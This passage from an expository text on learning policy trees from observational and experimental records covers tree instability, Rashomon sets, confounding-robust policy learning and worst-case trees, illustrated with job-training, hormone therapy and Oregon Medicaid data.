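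A table of propensities, the estimated chances of each person receiving each treatment, would let readers judge whether the records support a comparison. In Knaus's table, the chance of being sent on a computer course ranges from 0.003 to 0.098, with a median of 0.013. Knaus argues that the worryingly low minimum mostly reflects how few people took these courses. The most heavily weighted person accounted for only 0.5% of the total weight, and every programme had participants with similarly low propensities.

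The most useful addition to the tree is probably the estimated effect of every treatment in each leaf. For the tree that sends men to vocational training and women to computer courses, these effects follow from Knaus's estimates by gender and are expressed as months of work gained compared with no programme.

| Leaf | Vocational | Computer | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.70 | 2.25 | 3.30 |
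| Women | 2.60 | 4.78 | 1.63 |

The tree's two leaves look equally definite, but the computer course is well ahead for women, while the choice for men is close. Vocational training leads language courses for men by only 0.4 months, and both estimates have standard errors of about half a month, so there is little basis for choosing between them. Knaus estimated these effects from the same records that produced the tree, so an agency should recalculate them on people whose records were not used to build it.

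### Many trees with almost the same value

A search returns the tree with the highest average score, but many others may score almost as well. Suppose the second-best tree is truly worse by 0.01, and the estimated difference between the two varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.02. The worse tree will then score higher in about 31% of samples, or 16% with four times as many records. There are usually several close competitors, which makes it more likely that the search returns a worse tree.

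Related features can easily produce rival trees that fit the data about equally well. If the old patients are mostly the same people as the severely ill ones, a test on age and a test on severity divide patients in nearly the same way, and a few records can decide which test the search picks. A different test at the top changes which patients reach the tests below, so the rest of the tree may change too. A proof of optimality does not prevent this, because it covers only the records used to learn the tree.

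The GAIN researchers divided the records into ten parts and learned a one-test tree ten times, leaving out a different part each time, so any two samples shared eight-ninths of their people. Six of the trees assigned the programme to people who had finished high school, and the other four assigned it to people with children.

Trees of depth two were "reasonably stable" in the same exercise. A tree with one test had to choose between two rules of similar value. The depth-two tree learned from all the records used both, applying one to people who had been paid three quarters before the programme and the other to people who hadn't. Trees of depth two were less stable when the scores came from inverse propensity weighting, and for some people most of the ten trees disagreed with the one learned from all the records.

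In Knaus's data, two trees with similar estimated gains assign most people to different courses. The tree that splits on gender gains an estimated 3.27 months of work compared with no programme. When the search couldn't use gender, it split on past income instead and assigned everyone to a computer or language course, for an estimated gain of 3.44 months. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.41, so there is no detectable difference in the average result. But the first tree assigns all the men, 56% of the population, to vocational training, which the second tree never assigns. At least 56% of people would therefore take a different course depending on which tree the agency used.

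Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to handle this. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) describes statistical inference about the stability of policy trees as an open question. An agency can do what the GAIN researchers did and report, for each person or leaf, how many of the relearned trees assign the same treatment. This is more informative than counting how many trees look the same, because trees that look different can assign the same treatments. In the earlier four-patient example, a tree with age at the top and one with severity at the top both treated only the young, severe patient.

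### Is the split the reason?

A tree's splits show how a treatment was chosen, but not why it works. If a tree sends a man to vocational training because he is a man, he can check that this is how the agency made the decision. But the training may work for him because of something correlated with gender, such as past income, occupation or a factor the data doesn't record.

Rehill and Biddle make a similar point about effects that differ between groups. Even if an experiment assigns schooling at random, it doesn't assign gender or parents' occupations at random, so a larger effect in one group is only correlated with membership of that group. If a GAIN tree shows that high-school graduates benefit, an official can't conclude from it that finishing school would make people benefit more.

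Near-equal trees also make a decision harder for the agency to defend. Someone refused a place can ask why the agency did not use an equally good tree that would have given them the place. "It scored highest" is a poor answer if the lead is well within the margin of error. But officials can also choose, from trees of similar value, one that relies on facts they can verify or that treats groups more equally, and they can defend that choice openly.

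### Listing the alternatives

To choose in this way, officials need to know the alternatives. A Rashomon set contains every model that performs within a chosen margin of the best one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) finds the complete set for small classification trees. It also reports that random forests, although they contain many different trees, do not sample this set effectively.

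A complete list can be too long to use. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) addresses "anytime" enumeration, which a user can stop early. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) avoids listing the trees. Different trees often group a new case with the same past records and so lead to the same constraints on the decision. This makes it possible to represent the set more compactly and look for a decision that is robust across the whole set.

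This work is mainly about prediction, but when all the features are yes-or-no, policy trees of depth two are usually few enough to list by brute force. For larger trees, an analyst can use the mixed-integer model and forbid each tree once the solver has found it. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the variables for the three tests in the best tree of depth two, the extra constraint is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ 2

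The solver then returns the best tree that differs in at least one test, and the analyst repeats this until the returned tree's value drops below the chosen margin. Each tree takes several minutes, so this is practical for a few dozen alternatives but not thousands.

### When the records omit a cause

Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known case in which observational records were misleading. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large observational study, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. A parallel randomised trial found the opposite, and the investigators stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had risen dangerously. One likely explanation, described in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018), is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise and eat well, which the records didn't capture. A policy tree learned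 from those records could have been short, clear and optimal on the data, and still have harmed the women who followed it.

Kallus and Zhou don't assume that such hidden causes are absent. They assume a limit on their strength, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case within that limit. They call the limit Γ, but Λ avoids confusion with treatment scores. Take people with the same recorded features. Those who would do well on a treatment may have been more or less likely to receive it than those who would do badly. The assumption is that, for every person,

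1/Λ ≤ (true odds of receiving the treatment) / (odds estimated from recorded features) ≤ Λ

With Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Λ = 2, the true odds of receiving a treatment could be anywhere from half to twice the estimated odds. Suppose a patient received the low dose, and the estimated propensity for that dose was 0.2. The patient would normally count as five people. The estimated odds are 1 to 4, so the true odds could be between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2, and the patient could count as three to nine people.

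The worst case for a treatment gives the most weight to patients who did badly on it and the least to those who did well. Suppose 100 similar patients were split evenly between a new treatment and the standard one, and 70% did well on the new treatment compared with 50% on the standard one.

| Λ | New treatment, worst case | Standard, best case | Smallest possible gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
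| 1 | 70.0% | 50.0% | +20.0 points |
| 1.2 | 66.0% | 54.5% | +11.5 points |
| 1.5 | 60.9% | 60.0% | +0.9 points |
| 2 | 53.8% | 66.7% | −12.8 points |

Kallus and Zhou's method switches only if the smallest possible gain is positive, which here is true for Λ up to about 1.53. If the search can choose standard care and the real confounding is within the limit set by Λ, the chosen policy can't do worse than standard care, except through sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate.

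Other methods maximise the worst-case value of the policy itself, as Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023) explain in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*. This can lead to a different choice from comparing the policy with standard care. At Λ = 2, the worst case is 53.8% for the new treatment and 33.3% for the standard one, so these methods choose the new treatment, even though switching might make patients 12.8 points worse off. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid doing harm should therefore prefer the comparison with standard care. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) develop doubly robust scores for both criteria in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, which Kallus and Zhou had left for future work.

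### Caution has a price

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the hormone data, learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, which stood in for relief from menopausal symptoms. With a small bonus, the cautious method treated almost no one, which avoided harm. With a moderate bonus, ordinary methods produced policies worse than treating nobody, while the cautious method, for some values of Λ, did better than treating nobody. With a large bonus, nearly everyone should have been treated, and the ordinary policy beat the cautious one.

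These policies were smooth formulas, but Kallus and Zhou also give a mixed-integer version for trees. For any fixed tree, finding the worst weights is a linear program. A standard result called duality rewrites that program so the solver can combine it with the search for the tree. Mixed-integer optimisation may have an advantage here, because the worst weights in one leaf depend on the treatments in other leaves, which makes a recursive search difficult. The advantage would probably disappear with methods that give each person a fixed worst-case score.

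The method can't determine Λ, because the data don't include the missing features. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded feature in turn and seeing how much the treatment odds change. In the hormone data, most features other than age changed the odds by a factor of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. A policy designed for Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value were between 1.1 and 1.2. One designed for 1.14 remained safe up to about 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding. This assumes the missing features matter no more than most of the recorded ones, which may be too optimistic when the missing feature is a doctor's impression of how frail someone is.

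An agency that can't settle on a value could publish the break-even point for each leaf, like the 1.53 above. Doctors could then judge whether any factor they know about but the records omit is strong enough to overturn the recommendation.

### A worst-case tree for health insurance

Randomising an offer removes hidden confounding of who gets it, but some untestable assumptions remain. In the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, a lottery gave some households the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some people would have enrolled without winning, and some winners never enrolled. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) studies compliers, the people who enrol only if they get the offer. The winners who enrolled are a mixture of compliers and people who would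 have enrolled anyway, and nobody can tell which are which.

The usual solution is to assume principal ignorability, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, compliers have the same average outcomes as the people they are mixed with. Park and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the odds of being a complier depend on the outcome, up to a limit Λ. They then choose the tree of a fixed depth with the highest worst-case average outcome among compliers.

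A hypothetical leaf shows how this can change a recommendation. Suppose 60% of winners who enrolled have good mental health, and half of them are compliers. Among losers who didn't enrol, 55% have good mental health and 80% are compliers. If Λ = 1, the offer looks better, by 60% to 55%. If Λ = 2, the worst case for compliers is 46.7% with the offer and 50% without it, so the recommendation changes to "no offer". The estimate for winners falls further because that group has a larger share of non-compliers, who might differ from the compliers.

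In the Oregon data, if the assumption was even modestly wrong, the offer might have had no effect on compliers' mental health. When it allowed for larger departures from the assumption, the worst-case method favoured offering access to everyone, as long as places were free and unlimited. More doubt about the assumption led to a more generous policy, even though the evidence for insurance was no stronger, because the worst case without an offer was worse than the worst case with one.
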